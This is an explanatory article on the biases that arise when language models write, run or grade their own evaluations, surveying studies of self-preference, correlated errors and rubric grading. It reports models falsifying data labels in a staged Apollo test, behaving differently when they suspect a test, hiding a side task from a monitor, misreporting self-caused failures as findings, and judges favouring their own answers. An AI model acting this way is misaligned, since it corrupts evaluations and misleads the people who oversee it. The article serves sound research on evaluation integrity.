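# Conflicts of interest when AI systems help design their own evaluations

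## Who makes an AI evaluation, and where conflicts of interest arise

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. It consists of a set of tasks, a method for scoring the answers, and software that runs the test and records the result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) points out that release decisions, regulatory assessments and scientific claims about AI all rely on these results. People used to do most of the work of making evaluations. Now language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write test questions, draft scoring criteria, grade answers and repair test software. Sometimes the model doing this work is the one being tested, or a closely related model.

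A conflict of interest exists when whoever shapes or scores a test has a tie to the system being tested that could bias the result. The definition does not require intent. A model can skew a test in its own favour without having any aim, and most of the measured cases look like that.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A hypothetical company plans a 200-question test of whether its new chatbot gives tenants sound answers about their leases.

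The first step is deciding what to measure, such as legal accuracy, plain wording, or whether the chatbot sends people to a lawyer when it should. People still make most of these choices, but how earlier models performed influences them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built several safety tests around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and risks published at release. Such tests are good at finding remaining weaknesses, but they put the older models at a disadvantage in any comparison because the conversations were chosen from those models' failures.

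The next step is to write the questions, which a model can do in minutes, while a person might spend weeks collecting them from tenants' forums. OpenAI used "attacker" models, including one called GPT-Red, to write prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help, then measured how often GPT-6 Astra refused. Because OpenAI had told the attackers to trick earlier GPT models, it expected those models to do worse. It took half the prompts from an attacker that had produced none of Astra's training data, so that Astra would not be rewarded just for being familiar with an attacker's prompts. Google's example comes from research on the method rather than a model release. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, a study from Google and ETH Zurich, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two competitors each write 200 passages per language pair for a translation test.

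Each question needs a standard for grading answers. This can be a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria, each of which an answer either meets or fails. For the lease test, one criterion might be that the answer mentions the landlord's duty to give notice before entering. Models also write reference answers and rubrics. In one version of the Google experiment, they wrote a reference translation along with each passage, which let them avoid passages they would translate badly.

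The grader prompt comes next. It contains the written instructions that a judge follows when scoring. A judge, or grader, is a model that scores or compares the outputs of models. OpenAI used an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to search Astra's written reasoning for signs that Astra behaved well only because it expected someone to check. In one test, which contained a planted target that Astra was supposed to leave alone, the grader prompt specified that a general awareness of being evaluated did not count as awareness of the trap. Without that line, the judge would presumably flag more of the same reasoning. A model can draft grader prompts, and developers already automate the search for prompts to give the tested model. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did this when testing whether its models could hide a forbidden side task from a monitor, using an automated search to find the prompts under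 which they hid it best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports the results.

The chatbot then answers the questions, and the judge marks the answers. In pairwise comparison, the judge gets two outputs and picks one. OpenAI used this form to check a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol received a real work session and a simulated one and had to name the real one. It picked Astra's simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In scoring on a scale, the judge gives each output a number, as in Anthropic's behavioural audit, where scores run up to 10. In rubric grading, the judge goes through the criteria one by one and adds up the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 describes an internal finance test of about 50 tasks for analysts that relies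 mainly on rubrics. HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, also relies mainly on rubrics.

Evaluation infrastructure is the code, settings and environments that run a test and record its score. Mistakes in it can change results even if every judgment is right. OpenAI corrected Astra's published HealthBench figures because of a misconfiguration. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, discovered that runs of Claude models it had labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. Models now work on this infrastructure too. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 debug the infrastructure used to evaluate Opus 4.6. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks, a language model generated the responses that real software would have given to Astra's commands.

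Finally, somebody has to decide what the score means and what to publish. Anthropic had Claude sort findings about Mythos 5.1's internal activity into patterns of behaviour, which people then reviewed. Outsiders rarely get the chance to correct a misinterpretation with their own results. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

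### Why developers hand this work to models

Evaluators use AI systems to help design tests partly to save money and time. Xu and colleagues note that new human-written tests are slow and expensive to build, and may not be feasible for languages with little data. Meanwhile, models reach the top of a new leaderboard within months.

The system cards describe many tests that have become too easy for recent models, and someone will have to write replacements soon. OpenAI retired two older tests of prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are placed in material that a model reads, because recent models had nearly solved them. Astra scored 99.99% on a related test. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and Anthropic concluded that its current cyber tests could no longer track progress.

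The other pressure to use model judges is volume. They can read 54,000 coding sessions, each in two versions, before a release, which no team of people is going to do. They can also assess open-ended text that simple automatic metrics handle badly. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback in education, lists this advantage alongside scale and cost.

### A conflict of interest without a motive

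*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, calls self-grading "a conflict of interest" and then measures it. In the main runs each of eleven models graded its own conversations. The researchers afterwards had all eleven grade every conversation, which gave an 11 × 11 table of scores. A high score in that table can mean that the assistant was good, that the judge was generous, or that this judge favoured this assistant. To isolate the favouring, they computed for each judge *j* and assistant *a*:

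residual(*j*, *a*) = score(*j*, *a*) − average score of *a* across all judges − average score given by *j* across all assistants + average of the whole table

A judge that is merely strict or generous gets residuals of zero. All eleven models had a positive residual on their own conversations. The average was 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, and the smallest was 0.5.

Differences in leniency between judges mattered far more than self-preference. The strictest judge gave an average of 40.4 points and the most lenient 72.0. When one judge grades every model, leniency raises all the scores together and has little effect on the ranking. When each model grades itself, a lenient judge raises only its own score. A lenient model could therefore gain many times more than it would from self-preference, even without any favouritism. The study reports self-graded results for the closed models and a consensus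 verdict for the open ones, whose weights anyone can download.

### Three routes to a biased score

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and one cause is a shared style. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, drawing on earlier experiments, explains that a judge gives higher marks to text that fits the patterns it learned in training, whoever wrote it. The judge's own text fits those patterns well, and text from another model with similar training data may too, so switching judges does not always help. The same bias can arise when models write the tasks. Xu and colleagues found that each model's passages resembled one another even across unrelated topics, and that each model came first in the translation test it had written and graded. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests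 for self-preference in rubric grading, where separate criteria leave less room for taste.

Telling an AI grader who wrote a text can change the score it gives. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade the same transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and varied only the stated author, so style could not explain any difference in scores. The model was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written them. The effect is tiny, but Anthropic tests for it because it could grow into a kind of collusion.

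Shared mistakes work differently. Suppose a judge has no answer key and uses its own answers as one. It then marks a model right whenever the two agree, so that:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Here P stands for the share of questions. In a hypothetical lease test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, the judge gets 80 right and the chatbot gets 70. Both are right on 65, only the chatbot is right on 5, only the judge is right on 15, and both are wrong on the other 15. If their wrong answers were spread randomly across the three wrong options, they would match on 5 of those 15, and the chatbot would get its true score of 70. If their wrong answers match on 9, the chatbot gets 74.

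In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each model they used as a judge inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from its own provider. It also marked down stronger models, because it gave no credit for a right answer when its own was wrong. A developer that uses last year's model to grade this year's may therefore get some wrong answers marked right and some right answers marked wrong. Grading against correct reference answers would remove much of the problem, but open-ended tasks often have none.

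Checking the judge for consistency may not reveal the fault. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that an error shared by several models leaves no contradiction to detect if it is consistent with the rest of their answers.

Researchers have observed both of these routes in ordinary evaluations. There is much less evidence for the remaining route, in which a model with its own aims could deliberately influence an evaluation, for example by writing easy questions for a related model or altering the code that records its own score. Anthropic raised this possibility for Opus 4.6 and found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent goals that conflicted with its developer's.

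A staged test reported in OpenAI's system card comes closest to a positive finding. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, placed models in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI systems. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. The test shows at most that models will sometimes corrupt the kind of data that evaluations depend on, because the simulated project was not an evaluation of Astra or Sol. Astra's low rate is not very reassuring. Apollo considered it weak evidence because the model's reasoning often included remarks that it was probably in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found no sabotage of safety research by Astra in its own simulations.

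A tie between an evaluation and a model it tests does not always produce a bias. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models understand the rules by which software accepts or rejects version numbers, and language models proposed many of its questions. No model did significantly better on questions from its own developer's models. Gemini did worse on them, scoring 70.0% against 83.9% on questions from other developers' models. However, each model had only 60 questions from its own developer's models, and even a 10-point advantage for GPT-4.1 was not statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed a moderate bias.

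### How closely evaluator and evaluated are related

The model that helps design an evaluation may be the same model being evaluated, a related one, or one with no known connection to it. Models from one developer that share a design, training data or an ancestor form a model family, and most documented cases involve models from the same family.

| Tie | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The model evaluates itself | The main runs of *Composition, Not Conversation* |
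| Sibling | Another model of the same family evaluates it | Judges scoring models from their own provider in the study by Kim and colleagues |
| Predecessor | An earlier model evaluates a later one | Claude Mythos 5 as judge of Mythos 5.1 at Anthropic |
| Successor | A later model evaluates an earlier one | Claude Opus 4.8 checking Opus 4.6's training sessions for cheating, also at Anthropic |
| Trained on the other's output | One of the two learned from text that the other wrote | A possible tie for Mythos 5.1, whose training data included text from unnamed other models |
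| Unrelated | No known common developer, ancestor or training data | GPT-4.1 grading Gemini's translations in the experiment by Xu and colleagues |

An AI judge can have different ties to the models it evaluates. Opus 4.8 checked the training sessions of both its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and its successor, Mythos 5.1. Using the same judge for both keeps the standard constant, but the judge's tie to each model still differs.

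The last row of the table is the least certain. Kim and colleagues found that two models are more likely to share wrong answers if they have the same developer or the same design. Each factor added about 7 or 8 percentage points in a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, but a common developer added only about 2 points among the 71 models. Accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as other accurate models, whoever had developed them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. A developer that wants an independent judge therefore has to measure independence rather than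 infer it from the company name. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model against ground truth, meaning a verdict that does not depend on the judge, such as a program's check or an expert's label.

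## Judges that prefer their own summaries

Much of the research on self-preference goes back to an experiment on news summaries that had no ground truth of this kind. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether a model prefers a text because it wrote that text. Earlier studies had found that models favoured their own output in dialogue and summarisation, but had not explained why. A judge might favour its own writing because it recognises it, or for some other reason that would lead it to give the same score if another model had written the text.

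The researchers count a model as recognising its own text if it can pick that text out from others. They do not claim that the model has any notion of itself.

### Choosing the better summary and naming its author

The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which pair every article with a human summary. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, summarised the same articles. XSUM summaries were one sentence of at most 30 words, and CNN/DailyMail summaries were three or four short highlights. The researchers matched the punctuation and initial capitals of the models' summaries to the human ones, so that formatting would reveal less about the source of each summary.

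Each model then acted as a judge, reading an article with two unlabelled summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, and choosing the better one. In a separate prompt, it had to choose the one it had written. The researchers recorded how much probability the model put on each option, so a judge that put 70% on its own summary scored 0.7. When the two summaries swapped places, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two scores.

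The models also judged summaries one at a time, either rating each from one to five or answering yes or no when asked if they had written it. To put these ratings on the same scale, the researchers divided the judge's rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings for that summary and a rival one. A judge that gave its own summary a 4 and the rival summary a 3 would score 4/7, or 0.57.

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human-written ones but not from those of the two GPT models. When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it rarely labeled any summary as its own, including the ones it had written.

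The experiment included no human ratings of quality, so part of the evidence of bias comes from comparing the models' scores. Suppose GPT-4 scores 0.7 for preferring its own summaries to GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 made the same choices, it would score 0.3 for preferring its own, and the two scores would add up to 1. The scores of every pair of models added up to more than 1, which Panickssery and colleagues took as indirect evidence that both models sometimes favoured their own summaries without good reason. But if GPT-3.5 could not tell which summary was better, it would score about 0.5, and the total would be 1.2 without any favouritism. This explanation is hard to rule out because GPT-3.5 reversed more than half of its choices when the order of the summaries changed.

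### Does recognition cause preference?

The researchers changed how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries by fine-tuning them (training the finished models a little further) on pairs of summaries labelled with the correct author. They used 500 articles for training and another 500 for testing. After training, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time and preferred them more strongly than before. Across versions of the models, preference increased roughly linearly with recognition. The effects of training on one news collection also carried over to the other.

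If fine-tuning had improved the summaries, causation could run the other way, since a judge would be right to prefer better summaries. The researchers had judges compare summaries from before and after fine-tuning and found an average preference of 0.46 for the new ones, slightly below the 0.5 that would indicate no preference. They also fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels, or always answering "1". These versions followed the same linear trend, which the researchers took as a sign that the training procedure had not created the pattern.

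That control leaves some room for doubt because fine-tuning also made the models more certain of their choices, and the researchers calculated both scores from that certainty. A model that became more certain of every answer would move further from 0.5 on both scores.

In a simpler experiment, the researchers told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the names swapped, much as Anthropic later did with Mythos 5.1. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the names made no clear difference, and it did not change Llama 2's preferences on either dataset.

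Panickssery and colleagues describe their findings as initial evidence of a causal link between self-recognition and self-preference. They say that proving the link would require tools for inspecting a model's internals, which did not yet exist. They also mention a question-answering test by other researchers in which GPT-4 favoured itself less than GPT-3.5 did, the reverse of their own result. Their evidence is good enough to take recognition seriously as a possible cause, but it does not show how much of the preference is due to recognition.

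### The low-perplexity explanation

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × sum of ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the *i*-th token given the tokens before it. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token had a probability of 0.1.

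A model usually writes text to which it assigns high probability. In the summary experiment, the researchers ensured this by setting each model to choose the most probable token at every step. If judges reward low perplexity, they will favour their own text as a side effect. This would account for the shared-style bias described earlier. It also fits well with the finding that all three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human, since human wording is presumably the least predictable to a model.

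The two explanations are hard to distinguish because low perplexity is also a clue to authorship, one that programs for detecting machine-written text rely on. If recognition is the cause, a developer may be able to remove the bias just by disguising the judge's own text, but if predictability is the cause, the judge could be just as biased towards a sibling model or a competitor that writes the same way.

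### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model should usually prefer its own answers to those of weaker models. News summaries have no agreed right answer, so they can't be used to test whether a model prefers its own more often than it should. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead used tasks with answers that can be checked: 500 mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and short programs that can be tested by running them.

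The judges were eleven open models from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, which ranged from a very small Llama to GPT-4o. The judge could pick a winner or declare a tie. It evaluated every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the researchers counted a tie if it picked a different winner each time.

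Models that solved more problems were also better judges. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in coding. The better models also chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to do so. In pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the largest Qwen model was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer in mathematics, and a Llama model of similar size was right about 95% of the time. In factual knowledge and coding, the figures were between 81% and 89%.

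The researchers then looked only at the pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. A judge that chooses its own answer in such a pair shows harmful self-preference. The largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, did so 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. In both areas, the better a model was at the task, the more often it chose its own answer when that answer was wrong.

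A judge can score 97% on the first measure and 86% on the second because they count different things. Suppose a hypothetical judge sees 1,000 pairs in which exactly one answer is correct, and its own answer is the correct one in 960 of them. It chooses itself in all 960, and also in 34 (85%) of the 40 pairs where it is wrong. Of its 994 choices of itself, 960 are right, so 96.6% of its self-preference is legitimate, yet it has caught only 6 of its 40 mistakes. A judge that chose itself every time would still reach 96%. A high legitimate share is therefore strong evidence that the model solves problems well, but very weak evidence that it can judge its own work.

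### Gold judgments for open-ended answers

Most of what developers use judges for has no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a substitute that they call gold judgments: the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which was among the main judges under test. Their measure of bias is a subtraction:

bias = share of comparisons the judge awards to itself − share the gold judges award to it

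They applied it to 500 examples each of general instructions, questions that test truthfulness, and German-to-English translation.

Subtracting the gold judges' score can reverse a conclusion about whether a model favours itself. On the general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B, while the gold judges awarded it 54.5%. By that standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Llama awarded Qwen 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' judgements would suggest that Qwen favoured itself.

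Gold judgments are still the opinions of models, not ground truth. To test them, the researchers had people compare 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. People preferred the large model in 63% of pairs, and the gold judges preferred it in 66%, but the two agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. Two judges who voted independently at those rates would agree about 54% of the time, so the gold judgments contain real information but also a good deal of error. They are more useful for estimating an average than for deciding which answer in a given pair is better.

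By this measure, small models were much more biased than large ones. When Qwen models were compared with Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points, while the 14-billion-parameter version overrated itself by only 2.1. This seems to contradict the finding that better models are more likely to stick to their wrong answers.

### Wrong answers that win without favouritism

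A judge that chose at random would do about as badly as the smallest Qwen model. Suppose that model's answers deserve to win only 5% of comparisons. If it cannot tell good answers from bad ones and chooses at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time. Its measured bias will then be 45 points, even though it has no preference for its own work.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that this problem runs through much of the earlier research. They split the overall bias into two parts:

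bias = (share of pairs the judge should lose × how often it picks itself there) − (share it should win × how often it rejects itself there)

This also resolves the apparent contradiction about size. A strong judge might deserve to win 90% of its comparisons. If it picks its own summary in 80% of those it should lose and rejects it in 5% of those it should win, its bias is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 points. A weak judge might deserve to win 30%. If it picks its own summary in 60% of those it should lose and rejects it in 40% of those it should win, its bias is 42 − 12 = 30 points. The strong judge is more likely to pick its own summary when the other one is better, but that situation is so rare that its total bias is smaller.

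On a task with a known answer, a judge that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is correct. It got the question wrong itself, so any wrong answer may have a fair chance of winning, whoever wrote it. Counting how often the judge picks its own wrong answer therefore doesn't separate the two explanations.

To separate the two, the researchers kept the question and the rival's correct answer, and replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. The judge then had nothing of its own to favour. The difference between the two results is the part that could be self-preference:

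excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

In the hypothetical lease test from the first section, suppose the chatbot answers 40 questions wrongly and then judges its answers against a competitor's correct ones. It picks its own answer on 16 questions. When a third chatbot's wrong answers replace its own, it picks those on 14. An ordinary count would report harmful self-preference on 16 of the 40 questions, or 40%. The chatbot picks its own wrong answers on 2 more questions than it picks the third chatbot's, which is 5% of the 40.

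Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to reproductions of four studies, including the summary experiment, the tests with known answers and the one with gold judgments. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that a separate set of judges considered the answer inferior. A selection of the results shows how uneven they are:

| Task | Judge | Average probability of picking its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer | Examples |
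|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points | 1,476 |
| General instructions | Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points | 324 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6% | −5.1 points | 144 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Factual knowledge | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |
| Factual knowledge | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
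| News summaries (XSUM) | GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

The smallest Qwen model chose as if at random. It picked its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time.

Self-preference was measured as the probability that a judge picks its own inferior answer, which would be zero for a perfect judge. On average, 89.6% of it was explained by a baseline, the judge's rate of picking someone else's wrong answer on questions it had also failed. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own inferior answer 54.1% of the time, 20.0 points above its baseline, so the baseline explains 63% of the measured self-preference. For Llama-3.2-3B the baseline explains more than 100%, because that model was less likely to pick its own wrong answers than someone else's. After correction for the baseline, the bias was zero or negative in 44% of the experiments and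 lost statistical significance in about half.

The reduction was not tenfold for every judge. The excess was largest in some of the most capable models, where a judge picked its own wrong answer about 60% of the time but would have picked another model's wrong answer only about 40% of the time. The correction also changes which judges appear most biased. In coding, Qwen2.5-72B went from one of the least biased judges to the most biased. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes another study, in which Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

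The news summaries are the hardest result to reconcile with the original claim. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were both less likely to pick their own inferior summaries than those of other models, by 18 to 23 points. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because inferior summaries, unlike wrong multiple-choice answers, can differ greatly in quality. GPT-5, which comes from the same developer as both judges, decided which summaries were inferior. If it rated the judges' summaries too generously, the ones it still rejected would be unusually poor, and GPT-4 would have good reason to reject them too. The result does undermine the summary experiment as proof of favouritism, but I would need more than 59 to 173 examples per test to conclude that these models were biased against themselves.

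Wrong verdicts do as much harm to anyone who relies on the scores when they come from ignorance as when they come from favouritism. The chatbot in the lease test still awards itself 16 comparisons it should have lost, and only 2 of them are related to whose answer it was. Ignorance needs a different remedy, however, because replacing the judge with another model that fails the same questions would fix very little. Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend checking how well a model performs a task before letting it judge that task, and the corrected results make this advice more important.

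They also recommended having the judge reason in writing before giving a verdict, because this reduced harmful self-preference in their tests. That advice has held up less well. With the new baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped in some cases, but Qwen models often showed more self-preference after reasoning. Chen, Wang and colleagues had also found that a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B overrated itself by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version.

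### Hiding who wrote the answer

Teachers often grade exams without names to avoid favouring particular students. The judges in most of these experiments already did not see authors' names, so blind grading would also have to hide the author's style.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested self-preference on 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and gave a short explanation. Five models then judged pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer in 73% of its comparisons, but its answer was correct in 66%. When a judge's own answer was wrong, picking that answer correlated with identifying it as its own, at 0.63.

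The researchers then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognise their own wrong answers and less likely to choose them. In a test with four other judges, Mistral Small chose correctly in 33.5% of these cases, up from 26.8%, and the other three improved by about 3 percentage points each. These gains are modest, and Mistral Small still chose its own wrong answer about two times in three.

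Two checks count against the possibility that the synonyms worked simply by making the answers worse. Thirty people compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality. The same edits also affected a judge much less when another model had written the answer. Ignorance alone cannot explain this second result, because the judge faced the same questions and edits in both cases. Recognition could explain it, but so could low perplexity, since an unexpected synonym makes a text less predictable mainly to the model that wrote it.

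Mahbub and Feng also had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. Recognition and harmful self-preference both went up, even though changing just two words had helped. Their explanation is that without a difference in style to go on, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own. If judges simply preferred text with low perplexity, self-preference should have fallen, because the paraphrase should have made the rival's answer more predictable too. Judges may also paraphrase an explanation less convincingly when they disagree with it.

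Another experiment tested whether judges favor their own style or the answer they agree with. The researchers attached the judge's explanation to the rival's correct option, and the rival's explanation to the judge's wrong one. After the swap, the three stronger judges chose the correct option more often, while the two weaker judges became less accurate. So style sways strong judges, sometimes enough to overturn their original choice, but they respond to other things too.

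Chen, Wang and colleagues had more success with a different kind of rewriting. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same new style. The bias of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when both answers had an "attractive" style, and that of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9 with a humorous one. This may have worked better because neither answer sounded like the judge, whereas Mahbub and Feng made both sound like it. The tasks also differed. Open-ended instructions leave more room for taste, while a multiple-choice question forces the judge to take a side.

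Blind grading can therefore reduce the part of the bias that depends on wording, but it cannot hide an answer's content, which the judge has to assess. A judge that wrongly treats notice from the landlord as unnecessary will mark down a correct answer about notice, whatever the answer's style or the name attached to it. Disguising answers can also make a judge less accurate. In the reading test, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell for the other three, including DeepSeek-V3.

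### Model output against better human work

Nearly all the judges in these experiments are now old or small, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested much more recent models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the group's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

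In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. On a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

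A model that makes mistakes like these could prefer worse work without favouring itself. If it did not notice that its own settings had caused the failures, it would have little reason to mark down a report with the same error. To tell this apart from self-preference, an evaluator could ask the model to compare the human's work with a different model's attempt that was as flawed as its own. If it chose that attempt as often as it had chosen its own, the problem would be its judgment of the task, and hiding the author would not help.

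## Rubric grading in medicine, coding and instruction following

Rubric grading gives a judge less room for personal preference than choosing between two whole answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, José Pombal, Ricardo Rei and André Martins found that judges using rubrics still showed self-preference, even where a program can check every criterion, though the size of the bias varied enormously between judges and between tests.

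### Twelve judges and three tests

In the study, twelve models from five families each answered the tasks and then graded all twelve sets of answers. They were three Gemma models from Google, three Qwen models from Alibaba, two Llama 4 models from Meta, GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. In the main runs, a judge saw one criterion at a time and marked whether the answer met it. The instructions did not name the model that wrote the answer.

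Two of the tests, IFEval and LiveCodeBench, have ground truth. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and its criteria are test cases that the code passes or fails. HealthBench, the test of medical answers, has 48,562 criteria written by physicians, which no program can check. As a substitute for ground truth, the researchers used the majority vote of five large models, one from each family.

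### How an accurate judge can have a ratio of 20

A judge can only be too generous about a criterion that the answer fails. Pombal and colleagues therefore count how often a judge lets such failures through:

overestimation rate(*j*, *a*) = criteria that model *a* fails but judge *j* marks as met ÷ all criteria that *a* fails

Some HealthBench criteria describe undesirable behaviour, and there the judge overestimates an answer by overlooking the behaviour. A high rate for the judge's own answers could simply mean that it is lenient with everyone, so the researchers divide it by the judge's rate for other families:

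ratio(*j*) = overestimation rate(*j*, *j*) ÷ average overestimation rate of *j* for models outside its family

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Suppose the lease test has five criteria for each of its 200 questions, 1,000 in all, and the chatbot grades itself and nine unrelated chatbots. Its own answers fail 50 criteria, and it wrongly passes 10 of those, a rate of 20%. Each other chatbot's answers fail 200, and it wrongly passes 2 of those, a rate of 1%, so its ratio is 20. If it makes no other mistakes, it has made only 28 in 10,000 verdicts, and its accuracy is still 99.7%. These mistakes raise its own score from 95% to 96% and each competitor's from 80% to 80.2%.

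GPT-5's results on LiveCodeBench were similar. Its verdicts were 97% accurate, but it wrongly passed 128 of the 337 test cases that its own code failed (38%), compared with an average of 1.9% for models from other families, a ratio of 20.15 (95% interval 16.57 to 24.58). Since each model faced about 5,800 test cases, the wrong passes added about 2.2 points to GPT-5's score and about 0.4 points to the average competitor's. Most of GPT-5's wrong verdicts must have been on correct code that it marked as failing, which the ratio doesn't count.

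Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrongly passed 38% of its own failures on LiveCodeBench. Its ratio was only 1.7 because it wrongly passed 22% of the failures of unrelated models as well. GPT-5 has the higher ratio because it was so much better at catching other models' mistakes. The ratios for the largest or most capable model in each family, with 95% intervals, show how little one test says about another:

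| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |

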